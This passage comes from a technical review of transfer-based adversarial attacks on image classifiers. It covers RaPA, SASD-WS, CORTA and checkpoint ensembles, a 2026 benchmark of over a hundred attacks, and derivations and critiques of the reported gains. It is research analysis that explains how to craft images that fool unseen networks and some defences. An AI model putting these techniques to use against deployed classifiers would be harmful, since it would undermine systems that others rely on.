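Wu, Ou and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks with Model Self-Enhancement*, wanted the benefit of a large ensemble of randomly pruned networks without running them. They first retrain the surrogate on ImageNet, in a stage they call sharpness-aware self-distillation (SASD). They fine-tune a copy of the surrogate, favouring flat regions of the loss, and then train the surrogate to reproduce the copy's output probabilities, again favouring flatness.

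The second stage, weight scaling, imagines pruning each convolutional weight with probability 0.07. If ω_i are the weights of the pruned networks and ω̄ is their average, then

(1/n) · Σ f(x; ω_i) ≈ f(x; ω̄) = f(x; 0.93 · ω)

The differences between the networks cancel to first order, as they do in LGV's averaged network, so a single network with every convolutional weight multiplied by 0.93 can replace the whole ensemble.

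The approximation is accurate only when the pruned networks' weights are close to their average, and it isn't obvious that they are here. With a pruning probability of 0.07, a pruned network's weights typically differ from the average by √(0.93 × 0.07), or about 26%, of the length of the original weight vector. Scaling may also help for a reason unrelated to ensembles. It reduces the gradient through a ResNet branch of three convolutional layers by about 20%, which favours the skip connections, as CFM's mixing does.

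In targeted attacks at 16/255 from ResNet-50 to Inception v3, the full method, SASD-WS, succeeded on 70.3% of images, compared with 54.5% for LGV, 13.2% for ghost networks and 7.8% for the unmodified surrogate. Wu and colleagues report an average lead of 12.2 percentage points over the best existing methods. That average includes attacks with VGG-16 as the surrogate, where LGV could not run with its default settings, leaving only weaker methods for comparison. On the nine surrogate and target pairs that included LGV, the lead was about seven points.

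### Random Parameter Pruning Attack

Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RaPA* (CVPR 2026), began by testing how much an adversarial image depends on particular weights. They used eight methods to build targeted adversarial images on a ResNet-50 surrogate, and each method fooled the surrogate at least 98% of the time. For each image, they then removed the 0.5% of weights most important to its success and tried the image on the surrogate again. They estimated importance as the square of Yang and colleagues' score, which ranks the weights in the same order as the score itself.

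The table shows each attack's remaining success, next to its average targeted success on six transformer-based targets. One of these is CLIP, which was trained on pairs of images and captions.

| Attack | Surrogate without its top 0.5% of weights | Transformer-based targets |
|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| Painting onto 3D objects | 19.9% | 24.8% |
| Resizing and padding, then restoring the size | 28.6% | 9.2% |
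| Admix | 29.9% | 17.1% |
| Pixel scaling | 31.9% | 18.4% |
| Shuffling and rotating blocks | 36.7% | 17.7% |
| CFM | 51.3% | 32.2% |
| RaPA | 64.5% | 45.0% |

Removing the least important 0.5% had almost no effect on any of the attacks. Su and colleagues conclude that existing attacks rely too heavily on a small subset of weights, which another network may not share.

The large drops alone are weak evidence for this, because removing the weights that matter most to any prediction is likely to change it, and the test includes no clean images for comparison. The differences between attacks are more informative, since attacks that remain more effective after pruning also tend to transfer better. The exception is painting the picture onto 3D objects, which ranks second from last on the surrogate but third on the transformers. An attack can therefore depend heavily on a few of the surrogate's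 weights and still transfer fairly well.

#### How the random masks work

At each step of building the adversarial image, RaPA makes five copies of the surrogate and sets a randomly chosen share p of the weights in each copy to zero, using a new mask for every copy. It then averages the five gradients and updates the image. The masks cover only fully connected layers and normalisation layers. The rate p is 5% for ResNet-50, 4% for DenseNet-121, 3% for CLIP, 2% for Inception v3 and 1% for ViT.

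A weight θ_i survives with probability 1 − p, so its average value is (1 − p)θ_i and its variance is p(1 − p)θ_i². Expanding the loss around the average weights gives

E[L] ≈ L((1 − p)θ) + ½ · p(1 − p) · Σ θ_i² · ∂²L/∂θ_i²

The first term is the loss of the network Wu and colleagues use, with all its masked layers scaled down. The second is the effect of the randomness that their approximation leaves out. It has the same form as the curvature term for random weight noise, except that larger weights receive more noise.

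Su and colleagues write the first term as L(θ), on the grounds that p is small. This drops a first-order effect that is proportional to p, as the second term is, so the dropped effect may be as large as the second term or larger. They also describe the second term as a regulariser that equalises the importance of the weights, but the term is a sum of each weight's importance, and an attack can reduce that sum without making the weights more equal in importance.

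They support their description with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when all values are equal. It averaged 0.08 across layers for RaPA, 0.12 for Admix, 0.19 for CFM and 0.32 for random resizing and padding. However, they first applied an exponential function to the importance values, which makes small values nearly equal. For example, importances of 0.001 and 0.1 have a Gini coefficient of 0.49 before the exponential and 0.02 after it. RaPA's low coefficient may therefore mean that individual weights matter less overall, as the formula predicts, and not that they matter equally.

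One comparison indicates that the second term is useful. Su and colleagues used the same SASD-retrained ResNet-50 but replaced the weight scaling with RaPA's random masks, and average success on the six transformer-based targets rose from 42.2% to 51.6%. RaPA also masks different layers, so the result does not isolate the effect of randomness, but it suggests that a single averaged network loses much of the benefit of the pruned ones. RaPA reached 45.0% on an ordinary ResNet-50 without retraining, slightly more than SASD-WS.

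#### Which weights to remove, and how many

Su and colleagues tested which layers to mask, using 16 targets that included the surrogate itself. On ResNet-50, masking only the normalisation layers gave an average success rate of 72.1%, masking only the convolutional layers gave 65.1%, and masking all layers gave 69.2%. Masking the single fully connected layer along with the normalisation layers raised success only to 72.4%. On ViT, which has many fully connected layers, masking those alone gave 63.9%, masking the normalisation layers alone gave 58.6%, and masking both gave 65.2%.

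In a ResNet, each batch-normalisation layer has one scale and one shift per channel. Setting the scale to zero replaces the entire channel with the same constant for every image. RaPA's gains from ResNet-50 therefore come mostly from removing whole features at random, which is closer to the dropout in ghost networks than to deleting individual connections.

Across pruning rates from 1% to 9%, average success on ResNet-50 had a mean of 66.3%. It peaked at a rate of 5% and stayed at least two points above the other methods at rates from 3% to 7%. As the rate rose, the copies disagreed more with one another and became less accurate on clean images. Su and colleagues see the best rate as a compromise between variety among the copies and their accuracy, much like the compromise that limited how much erosion ghost networks could use.

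#### The gains over earlier attacks

The main comparison used 1,000 images, 1,000 steps and a limit of 16/255. The figures for convolutional targets leave out the surrogate.

| Surrogate | Targets | CFM | FTM | RaPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Six transformer-based | 32.2% | 33.3% | 45.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | Six transformer-based | 22.3% | 22.8% | 40.3% |
| Inception v3 | Six transformer-based | 19.2% | Not reported | 27.8% |
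| ResNet-50 | Nine convolutional | 85.3% | Not reported | 88.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | Nine convolutional | 73.0% | Not reported | 84.7% |
| Inception v3 | Nine convolutional | 50.1% | Not reported | 64.7% |
| ViT | Ten convolutional | 40.1% | Not reported | 51.2% |

On transformers, RaPA beats FTM, the strongest competitor, by 11.7 points in attacks from ResNet-50 and 17.5 in attacks from DenseNet-121. Every method ran for the same number of steps, with five forward and backward passes per step, so the main computation was matched. Su and colleagues give no running times, but in Liang and colleagues' tests FTM took only about 11% longer than CFM, and a difference that small could not explain RaPA's lead.

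However, these tests used an unusually high 5,000 passes per image, compared with 300 in the original tests of CFM and FTM. RaPA gained more than the other methods from extra computation, so its lead is likely to be smaller when an attacker can run fewer passes. With ResNet-50, its average success rose by 15.9 points when it went from 300 steps with one pass each to 500 steps with five.

RaPA's advantage also shrank when the attack used several different surrogates. Su and colleagues attacked five convolutional networks together and tested on the six transformer-based targets. RaPA succeeded on 63.3% of images and CFM on 60.7%, a lead of 2.6 points, compared with 12.8 points when ResNet-50 was the only surrogate. Random masks seem to provide some of the same variety as extra architectures.

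The results from ResNet-50 varied between defences. RaPA achieved 43.2% targeted success, compared with 13.8% for CFM, on an Inception-ResNet trained on adversarial examples from several models. RaPA succeeded only 4.0% of the time against DiffPure, which uses an image-generating model to clean the picture before it is classified.

### Random or optimised changes

Su and colleagues also tried masking the weights that matter most to the current attack, which is the most direct way for a pruning method to hinder it. The table compares this with the other ways of choosing weights. All the attacks use ResNet-50 and random resizing, and the averages cover 16 targets, including the surrogate.

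| Weights removed at each step | Average targeted success |
|---|---|
| None | 42.0% |
| The most important 1% | 0.2% |
| The most important 0.1% | 27.7% |
| The most important 0.01% | 36.7% |
| The most important 0.001% | 38.9% |
| Weights with small absolute values (Diversified Weight Pruning) | 48.0% |
| The least important (MUP) | 57.3% |
| A random 5% in normalisation and fully connected layers (RaPA) | 72.4% |

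Removing the most important weights did not help at any pruning rate. Su and colleagues explain that the surrogate quickly loses the ability to guide the attack. Random masks avoid this because each important weight is missing from only about one copy in 20, so the attack cannot depend on that weight but can still use its gradient in the other 19. The methods also differ in pruning rate and in the layers they affect, so the selection rule alone does not explain the order in the table.

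Randomness alone is not enough either. Ghost networks averaged 29.7% in the same test, less than the attack with no pruning. Su and colleagues point out that ghost networks disturb only the skip connections on a ResNet, so where the random changes occur seems to matter a great deal.

RaPA's lead over FTM does not by itself show that random changes are better than optimised ones. FTM also includes CFM's random mixing, and it changes features in the deeper layers, while RaPA removes weights throughout the network. FTM and CFM differ only in the learned perturbation, so comparing them is a fairer test. On the same five transformers, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, FTM led CFM by 4.9 points in Liang and colleagues' test but by only 1.1 points in Su and colleagues' test. The second test used nearly 17 times as many passes, and CFM's success was 37.0%, up from 21.8% in the first. With that many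 passes, random mixing seems to achieve most of what the learned perturbations had added.

RaPA's lead also varies with the images. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test photographs, RaPA beat FTM by only 4.0 points (58.7% against 54.7%) when attacks crafted on ResNet-50 were tested on transformer-based targets. With ViT as the surrogate, FTM's average success rate on convolutional targets was 20.3%, compared with 56.6% for CFM and 73.0% for RaPA. Liang and colleagues had reported their main results only for convolutional surrogates. The learned perturbation may be too strong for a transformer at the same β, since too large a β also harmed the attack on ResNet-50.

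Random changes therefore look like the better default for targeted attacks when the attacker can run many passes. Optimised changes are useful when the attacker can run only a few, as long as the changes are mild and the surrogate can still recognise the target class. AWT's results suggest that optimised changes may be more useful in untargeted attacks, but this is uncertain without a comparison against random weight changes of the same size.

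## Perturbing weights and features together: CORTA, 2025

An adversarial image can fail on a target because the target's class boundaries differ from the surrogate's, or because the target computes different features from the same image. Most attacks before 2025 varied either the surrogate's weights or its features. *Consensus-Robust Transfer Attacks via Parameter and Representation Perturbations* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents CORTA, an untargeted attack that allows for both kinds of difference at once and needs only one surrogate. This group is separate from the teams behind ghost networks and the Bayesian attack, whose first authors are also named Li.

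Li and colleagues call the two causes of failure "decision-boundary variation" and "representation drift". Katzir and Elovici found that boundaries can differ even between networks with the same architecture and training data but different initial random weights. Drift matters because a change that strongly disturbs the surrogate's features may barely disturb the target's. CORTA handles boundary variation by considering shifts in the surrogate's weights, and handles drift by blending clean features into the attacked image's features.

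The published abstracts describe these parts but give no formulas, so the mathematics below is reconstructed from standard results and may differ from CORTA's own.

### Fooling a whole neighbourhood

Li and colleagues want one image to fool every plausible target in a neighbourhood of the surrogate. To write this down, let m be the wrong-class margin, which is the highest logit of any wrong label minus the logit of the true label. The image fools the network when m is positive. If Δ is a shift in the surrogate's weights w, and α is the share of clean features in the blend, the attack has to solve

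maximise over d: the minimum of m(x + d; w + Δ, α) over all ‖Δ‖ ≤ ρ and 0 ≤ α ≤ α_max

with no pixel of d larger than ε. Here ‖Δ‖ is the length of the shift, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The radius ρ and the limit α_max set the size of the neighbourhood. If the minimum is positive, every model in the neighbourhood gives a wrong label.

Ghost networks, LGV and the Bayesian attack instead aim for a high average loss over their variants, which can favour a different image. Suppose there are two variants and two classes. One image has margins of 6 and −1 on the variants, and another has a margin of 2.5 on both. The cross-entropy loss at margin m is log(1 + e^m), so the average loss is 3.16 for the first image and 2.58 for the second. Maximising the average selects the first image, although it fools only one variant, because the loss keeps growing after the label has changed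 and a very large margin on one variant can outweigh a failure on another. The worst-case objective selects the second image, which fools both variants.

In a second version of the abstract, on Microsoft's research site, Li and colleagues describe the problem as distributionally robust optimisation. The attacker considers a set of probability distributions over possible targets and maximises average success under the least favourable one. If the set contains a single distribution, the attacker maximises the ordinary average over variants. If it contains every distribution over the neighbourhood, the least favourable one puts all its probability on the hardest model, which gives the worst-case formula above. Sets between these extremes give a compromise between the average and the worst case.

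*Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (2021) used a similar objective to attack defences that retrain on the inputs they receive. The attacker looks for one set of altered inputs that defeats a family of models, each of which the defence could produce from slightly different inputs. The defence's training procedure determines which models are plausible. A transfer attacker knows much less about how the target was produced, so they have to choose the neighbourhood of models without this information.

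### From shifted weights to a penalty

Searching for the worst weight shift at every attack step would be expensive. For a small shift, however, the logits z change almost linearly:

z(w + Δ) ≈ z(w) + JΔ

J is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the weights. It has one row per class and one column per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which one logit changes as one weight changes. Its Frobenius norm, ‖J‖_F, is the square root of the sum of all its squared entries. The movement of the logits then has the limit

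‖JΔ‖ ≤ ‖J‖_F · ‖Δ‖ ≤ ρ‖J‖_F

The same norm appears if the weight shift is random. With independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² on every weight, the change in each logit has a variance of σ² times the sum of the squared entries in its row of J. Adding up the rows gives

E‖JΔ‖² = σ²‖J‖_F²

A smaller ‖J‖_F therefore limits both the worst-case and the typical random movement. Li and colleagues penalise its square and call this sensitivity regularisation. The attack searches for an image that raises the loss but whose logits depend only weakly on the surrogate's exact weights.

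An invented example shows how this can change the choice of image. Let a be the gradient of the margin with respect to the weights. To first order, the most harmful weight shift of length ρ points opposite to a and lowers the margin by ρ‖a‖. With ρ = 0.3, two candidate images might compare as follows.

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Margin on the original surrogate | 2 | 1.5 |
| Length of the margin's gradient, ‖a‖ | 5 | 2 |
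| Loss of margin in the worst case | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Margin left | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Shift length at which the attack can fail | 0.4 | 0.75 |

An ordinary attack would choose A, but B is safer if the weights might shift by 0.3. For any radius ρ below about 0.17, A keeps the larger margin even in the worst case.

The penalty is less precise than this example suggests because ‖J‖_F covers every logit, while the margin involves only two. On CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, most of the sum comes from the other 98 logits. The attack may therefore accept a lower loss to make irrelevant logits less sensitive. Penalising ‖a‖² would avoid this, but it would not account for weight shifts that make another label the strongest rival.

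Earlier results give some reason to expect the penalty to help. Su and colleagues observed heavy reliance on a few weights, which the penalty discourages because squaring the entries of J gives the largest ones most of the influence. Unlike RaPA's random masks or Chen and colleagues' weight tuning, the penalty can leave the weights unchanged and affect only the choice of image.

#### How the penalty differs from random noise

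A worst-case shift is much more harmful than a random one of the same length. A random shift spreads over all the weights, and most of it does not affect the margin. In a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, a random shift typically changes the margin about 1/3,300 as much as the worst-case shift. A random shift with the same effect would probably be far too long for the linear approximation to be accurate.

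Averaging the loss over weight noise can also have the opposite effect to CORTA's penalty. Take two classes again, and let p be the probability of the true label. If the margin is linear in the weights, expanding the loss to second order gives

E[L] ≈ L + ½σ² · p(1 − p) · ‖a‖²

Because the added term is positive and an untargeted attack maximises the loss, averaging favours images whose margin is sensitive to the weights, whereas CORTA penalises them. A targeted attack minimises the loss on the chosen label, so averaging then penalises this sensitivity, as CORTA does. The term becomes small once the surrogate is confidently wrong, because p is then close to zero.

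Weight sampling nevertheless made untargeted attacks transfer much better in the tests of LGV and the Bayesian attack. The networks' curvature, which the linear margin leaves out, probably matters more than this term. Comparing the penalty with random weights drawn around the same surrogate would show whether CORTA's worst-case approach is an improvement.

#### Computing the penalty

For a ResNet-18 with 100 output classes, J has more than a billion entries. Computing it row by row takes one backward pass per class, or 1,000 passes on ImageNet. A standard shortcut uses a vector v whose entries are randomly 1 or −1:

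E‖vᵀJ‖² = ‖J‖_F²

One backward pass gives vᵀJ, and another gives the gradient of its squared length with respect to the image. The estimate is noisy but correct on average. Li and colleagues describe CORTA as "lightweight", which suggests that it uses some such shortcut. They also call the penalty a first-order strategy because it relies on the linear effect of the weights. The penalty's gradient with respect to the pixels still contains second derivatives, since it measures how the image changes the network's sensitivity, so each step takes more computation than a plain attack step.

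### Blending clean and adversarial features

CORTA's other part blends the attacked image's features with clean ones in random proportions. If the clean features come from the same image, this is close to DHF's mixing rule, with α as the random share of clean features.

A simple case shows what the blend demands of the attack. If the rest of the network is linear and the same wrong label stays the strongest rival, the blended margin is

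(1 − α) · (adversarial margin) + α · (clean margin)

Suppose that the surrogate classifies the clean picture correctly, with a margin of −3, and that the attack raises the margin to 2. Mixing in 25% clean features lowers the margin to 0.75, so the attack still works. The margin reaches zero at 40%, and at 50% it is −0.5, so the surrogate is right again. To still work at 50%, the attack needs a margin above 3 before mixing. Unlike the weight penalty, feature mixing requires a larger attack margin when the surrogate is more confident about the clean picture.

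Li and colleagues estimate the effect of blending by Monte Carlo sampling, drawing several random blends and averaging the results. The sampling error falls with the square root of the number of draws, so halving it takes four times as many draws.

Averaging over blends is less strict than guarding against the worst one. In the linear example, the worst blend is always the one with the largest permitted share of clean features, so an attacker who wanted worst-case protection could use that blend at every step instead of sampling randomly. This would closely resemble ILPD, which uses a fixed share of clean features and still transfers well. Random blending has an advantage if the best response to a large share of clean features differs from the best response to a small share, as it can in a nonlinear network.

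### How the two parts combine

With S random blends and a constant λ that sets the strength of the penalty, one natural form of the combined objective is

maximise over d: (1/S) · Σ L(f(x + d; α_s), y) − λ‖J(x + d)‖_F²

The sum runs over the blends. An attack on this objective would work as follows:

1. Run the clean image through the surrogate and store its features.
2. At each step, run the current adversarial image through the surrogate with S random blends and average the losses.
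3. Estimate the squared Frobenius norm of J for the same image.
4. Subtract λ times this estimate from the average loss and take the gradient with respect to the image.
5. Take the usual signed step.

The surrogate's final layer shows how the parts can work against each other. This layer multiplies its input features h by a row of weights for each class. The derivative of a logit with respect to its own row is h, so on CIFAR-100 the final layer contributes 100 · ‖h‖² to the penalty, apart from a constant. The attack can lower the penalty by shrinking these features, but it must also produce a wrong label after blending, which requires a large effect on the features. The two terms therefore favour images that change the direction of the features towards a wrong class without making them much larger.

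The balance depends on λ. If λ is close to zero, the attack reduces to feature mixing, and if it is very large, the attack favours images with low sensitivity even if they do not fool any model.

### The certified lower bound

Li and colleagues prove a "certified lower bound" that links their approximations to the robust objective. Such a bound is useful because an attacker can raise it directly, and the worst-case result cannot fall below it.

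For the weight part, one such bound follows from the derivation above. The margin is the difference between two logits, so ‖a‖ is at most √2 · ‖J‖_F. For any positive constant c, ρ‖a‖ is also at most ρ²‖a‖²/(2c) + c/2. Combining the two gives

worst-case margin ≥ m − (ρ²/c) · ‖J‖_F² − c/2 − R

where R is the largest error of the linear approximation within the radius. This explains how a penalty on the squared norm can support a guarantee about the worst case, with ρ²/c in the role of λ. The guarantee also needs a limit on R, and networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, have sudden changes of slope that make such a limit harder to establish. For the feature part, an average over a few random blends can miss the true average, so any guarantee has to allow for sampling error.

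Such a bound can be correct but far too pessimistic. In the worst case, the margin of image B in the earlier table falls by only 0.6, leaving 0.9. If each of 100 logits has a gradient of length 2, ‖J‖_F is 20, and the bound based on it allows for a loss of √2 · 0.3 · 20, or about 8.5. That is too loose to confirm that the attack works. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a similar problem in defence research, where existing methods for distributionally robust optimisation often give loose bounds or need too much computation.

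More importantly, the bound covers only models inside the neighbourhood. As with weight sampling, this excludes every other architecture, and even a second ResNet trained from different random weights may lie far outside the radius. The bound therefore concerns how good the approximation is and cannot guarantee that an image will fool a real target.

The neighbourhood also depends on the relative scale of the weights, which can change without affecting predictions. For example, a tiny network that multiplies its input by two weights gives the same output whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 10 and 0.1. A weight shift of length 0.3 can lower the first network's combined multiplier from 1 to about 0.6, but moving the second network's small weight from 0.1 to −0.2 changes its multiplier from 1 to −2. Two surrogates that behave identically can therefore have very different sets of "plausible targets".

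Choosing the radius is also a practical problem. *Dynamic Parameter Optimization for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks* (2025) found that transfer first rises and then falls as an attacker transforms the image more strongly. It explains this with a model of how plausible networks are distributed around the surrogate, and uses the pattern to find good settings in fewer trials. Ghost networks and RaPA showed that transfer also rises and then falls as the surrogate is changed more strongly, so CORTA's ρ, or the λ used in its place, probably needs similar tuning.

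### The 19.1-point gain

Li and colleagues tested CORTA on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with both convolutional networks and vision transformers as targets. They report that it outperformed the best earlier transfer attacks, including ensembles. The NeurIPS abstract gives a gain of 19.1 percentage points over the best previous method. According to the version on Microsoft's site, this figure comes from a single pair of networks on CIFAR-100, with ResNet-18 as the surrogate and Swin-B, a vision transformer, as the target.

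The gain is therefore an example, not an average over targets. The abstracts leave out the two success rates behind it, and a rise from 20% to 39% would mean something different from a rise from 75% to 94%. They also omit the perturbation limit, number of steps, names of the competing attacks and running time. They don't give separate results for the weight penalty and the feature blending, so readers cannot tell from the gain how much each contributes or whether they work better together.

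#### How hard the pair is

*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model's Training* (2025), an earlier paper from largely the same group, shows why a gain from ResNet-18 to Swin-B would be valuable. Li, He and colleagues save copies of one network while it trains and attack many of them together. They discard copies whose validation accuracy is below 60% of the final value. Among the rest, they prefer those with a small gap between training and validation accuracy, because a large gap suggests that the network has started to memorise its training images.

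They tested this checkpoint attack on ImageNet with a limit of 16/255 and ten steps. The ensemble in the table has four networks, two of which are small vision transformers. Every attack is the plain iterative one unless marked otherwise in the table.

| Attack | Surrogate | Four convolutional targets | Four transformers | Swin-B alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Four architectures | 52.4% | 37.6% | 21.9% |
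| LGV | ResNet-18 | 85.2% | 29.1% | 25.7% |
| Checkpoints | ResNet-18 | 89.1% | 33.3% | 26.8% |
| Checkpoints with momentum | ResNet-18 | 95.2% | 53.2% | 45.6% |
| Checkpoints with momentum and random resizing | ResNet-18 | 97.4% | 61.0% | 50.5% |
| Checkpoints | ResNet-18 and ViT-Tiny | 91.1% | 61.8% | 45.1% |

The plain checkpoint attack nearly always fooled other convolutional networks but fooled Swin-B, a transformer, only about a quarter of the time. Using around 40 versions of a convolutional surrogate with different weights did not close the gap to transformers. This gives some support to CORTA's separate treatment of features.

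The architecture seems to matter more here than the training data. On CIFAR-10, the checkpoint attack's success rate averaged 99.9% on four convolutional targets when the surrogate and the targets shared their training images. It averaged 98.4% when their training images did not overlap, and 98.2% when the surrogate's images came from a different source. However, at a limit of 16/255, these rates are so close to 100% that they could hide a modest effect of the data.

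In the table, adding momentum to the checkpoint attack raised its success on Swin-B by 18.8 points, and adding checkpoints of a small transformer raised it by 18.3. Both gains are almost as large as CORTA's 19.1 points, although they come from a different dataset. CORTA's result would be stronger evidence for the new objective if both CORTA and its strongest competitor used momentum, because if only CORTA did, momentum alone might account for much of the difference.

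How researchers run a baseline can change its score just as much. In the checkpoint paper, LGV averaged 62.3% on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 as the surrogate. It had reached roughly 80% in the earlier Bayesian attack paper with the same type of surrogate and a quarter of the perturbation limit, though against different targets.

#### The comparison with ensembles

Whether an attack with one surrogate beats an ensemble depends on which networks the ensemble contains and how many. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues' checkpoint attack beat an ensemble of four networks by 8.2 points. When they expanded the ensemble to ten copies of each architecture, so that both attacks used 40 networks, the lead fell to 1.7 points.

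*TransferBench*, a framework for testing ensemble attacks, concludes more broadly that earlier evaluations were systematically biased because they used overly optimistic conditions and did not examine how the choice of surrogates affects transfer. It mainly concerns ensemble attacks that also make a few queries to the target, but the choice of surrogates matters just as much without queries. In the ImageNet tests above, the four-network ensemble did better than the ResNet-18 checkpoints on average over four transformers but worse on Swin-B, so a comparison based on Swin-B alone would have favoured the single surrogate.

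## Comparisons under common conditions, 2025 to 2026

Most of the gains described so far were reported in the papers that introduced each method, and those papers used different surrogates, targets, perturbation limits and baseline attacks. In 2023, *Towards Evaluating Transfer-Based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* argued that the field had no standard benchmark and that some attacks needed more thorough testing. In February 2026, Wang and colleagues made the largest attempt at such a benchmark, comparing more than one hundred transfer attacks under the same conditions.

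The comparisons used 1,000 ImageNet images and a perturbation limit of 16/255. Untargeted attacks took ten steps and targeted attacks took 300. Eight of the thirteen targets were standard models: four convolutional networks (ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3) and four transformer-based ones (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). The other five were defences. One was an adversarially trained network, and another was randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common label. The other three, HGD, NRP and DiffPure, are designed to remove the perturbation before a network classifies the image.

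The benchmark's tables of comparable attacks do not include CORTA, Feature Tuning Mixup (FTM) or RaPA, so the evidence for CORTA and RaPA still comes from the papers that introduced them. Li and colleagues presented CORTA only at the end of 2025.

### Untargeted results

The baseline, a momentum attack, averaged 38.3% over the thirteen models. The table shows the attacks that alter the surrogate, with a conventional ensemble for comparison. The published averages include the surrogate itself, or all four surrogates for the ensemble, so the last column averages only the four transformers, which none of these attacks used as surrogates.

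| Attack | What it does | All 13 models | Four transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost networks | Randomly damages features | 43.9% | 24.7% |
| MUP | Removes the least important weights | 46.6% | 33.0% |
| FAUG | Adds random noise to features | 49.2% | 39.6% |
| DHF | Mixes in a few clean features | 49.4% | 40.5% |
| LGV | Saves networks during extra training | 58.8% | 44.6% |
| ILPD | Mixes in many clean features | 63.3% | 60.6% |
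| Plain ensemble | Attacks four trained networks | 66.8% | 54.4% |
| Bayesian attack | Samples weights after fine-tuning | 74.1% | 71.0% |
| AWT | Tunes the weights against the image | 74.4% | 74.5% |
| DRA | Retrains the surrogate | 86.4% | 82.0% |

Every method beat the momentum attack, so simulated variation helps under common conditions, but the gains varied widely. Methods that make only small changes to an ordinary network gained 6 to 11 points. The largest gains came from methods that fine-tune the surrogate or do much more computation at each step.

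FAUG, which injects random noise into the surrogate's intermediate features, did almost as well as DHF, so clean features apparently have little advantage over noise at DHF's low mixing ratios. ILPD replaces a much larger share of the features with clean ones and did about 20 points better than either method on transformers. FAUG and ILPD also differ in how strongly they disturb the network and at which layers, so it would be better to compare ILPD with noise as strong as its mixing.

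The 9.9% score for ghost networks on Swin looks like a mistake. Ghost networks fooled Visformer 41.5% of the time, and the other attacks in the table did about equally well on the two models. Earlier results in *TransferAttack*, the same group's code library, give ghost networks 42.3% on Swin and 39.5% on Visformer. If the 9.9% should be 39.9%, the average for ghost networks rises to 46.2%, about the same as MUP's.

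### Which rows used one surrogate

In Wang and colleagues' comparison, ghost networks almost certainly had ResNet-50 as their only surrogate, although the table lists them as an ensemble attack, along with LGV and the Bayesian attack, and its caption gives four surrogates: ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3. An attack that optimises an image on four networks should fool nearly all of them nearly every time, as the plain ensemble did, with at least 99.4% on each. Ghost networks fooled ResNet-50 on 99.3% of images but Inception v3 on only 51.6%. The older results in *TransferAttack* show the same pattern. Ghost networks appear there among attacks that modify a single model, and their score is far higher on ResNet-101 (93.9%) than on any other network.

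LGV fooled Inception v3 80.6% of the time, which suggests that it also used only versions of ResNet-50. It is harder to tell which models the Bayesian attack used from its untargeted scores, which are above 96% on all four networks. Its targeted scores are more informative. It succeeded on 97.1% of images against ResNet-50 but 39.4% against Inception v3, where the plain ensemble reached 98.9%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that self-ensembles such as ghost networks tend to do worse than other ensembles, largely because their members are too similar. However, they compared ghosts of one network with an ensemble of four different networks. The Bayesian attack, also a self-ensemble, came first in the same table, and on transformers it beat the plain ensemble of four architectures by almost 17 points. Variants of one network can therefore work better than several different networks, at least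 when the attacker fine-tunes that network first.

Ghost networks, MUP, FAUG, DHF and ILPD are the easiest to compare, because each attacks a ready-made ResNet-50. LGV and the Bayesian attack should be compared separately, since both add training. The number of steps may also have weakened LGV's results, because a ten-step attack would normally use only ten of its 40 saved networks.

### The strongest untargeted attacks

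Much of AWT's high score in the table comes from PGN, which supplies its attack step and averaged 70.6% in the benchmark on its own. Tuning the weights added 3.8 points to that average. On the four transformers it added about seven, close to the gains Chen and colleagues had reported.

The Distribution Relevant Attack (DRA) fine-tunes the surrogate to classify images correctly while matching its image gradient to the distribution of real images in each class. Following that gradient uphill then moves a picture of a dog, for example, away from what dogs in the data look like. In principle, this direction depends on the data rather than on one network's weights, so other networks trained on similar data should respond to it too. DRA attacks only one network and does not simulate variation, yet it beat every self-ensemble by more than 12 points.

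OPS has the highest untargeted average in the benchmark, 91.2%, and averaged 94.8% on the four transformers. It combines transformation operators on the surrogate with random perturbations of the adversarial image. Wang and colleagues classify OPS as an input transformation, although applying an operator to the surrogate's input also creates a new model variant in the sense of the expected loss. The OPS results therefore support attacking many variants, but give no particular reason to vary the weights or the features.

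### Targeted results

Targeted attacks ran for 300 steps, the number Byun and colleagues used for Clean Feature Mixup (CFM). The logit attack, which only raises the chosen label's logit, is the natural baseline. L2T learns which combination of image transformations to apply at each step and leaves the surrogate unchanged. The table's last column gives each attack's best result against any defence other than HGD.

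| Attack | All 13 models | Four transformers | HGD | Best on another defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILPD | 1.6% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Logit attack | 14.8% | 10.8% | 32.6% | 0.1% |
| Plain ensemble | 26.2% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| CFM | 37.7% | 42.4% | 54.2% | 0.8% |
| OPS | 37.7% | 23.2% | 70.0% | 48.8% |
| Bayesian attack | 40.5% | 40.7% | 56.8% | 0.3% |
| SASD-WS | 42.2% | 38.0% | 76.3% | 0.9% |
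| L2T | 56.6% | 73.7% | 86.8% | 2.9% |

SASD-WS and the Bayesian attack have higher overall averages than CFM, but CFM did slightly better than both on transformers and needs no retraining. Most of SASD-WS's lead comes from other convolutional networks and HGD. The plain ensemble's average is even more misleading, because it comes almost entirely from the four networks the attack optimised on.

The logit attack fooled its own surrogate on only 57.2% of images, but this weakness does not explain CFM's advantage over it. In the older results in *TransferAttack*, with ResNet-18 as the surrogate, the logit attack fooled the surrogate 99.0% of the time but averaged only 4.2% on the same four transformers, while CFM averaged 16.6%. CFM was almost four times as successful as the logit attack in both versions.

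ILPD did well as an untargeted attack but failed as a targeted one, with only 14.2% success on its own surrogate. ILPD removes most of the image's effect on the features, and under that condition an image can probably still lose its true label far more easily than it can gain a particular new one. CFM mixes features at only a few layers on each pass, so the surrogate can still guide the attack.

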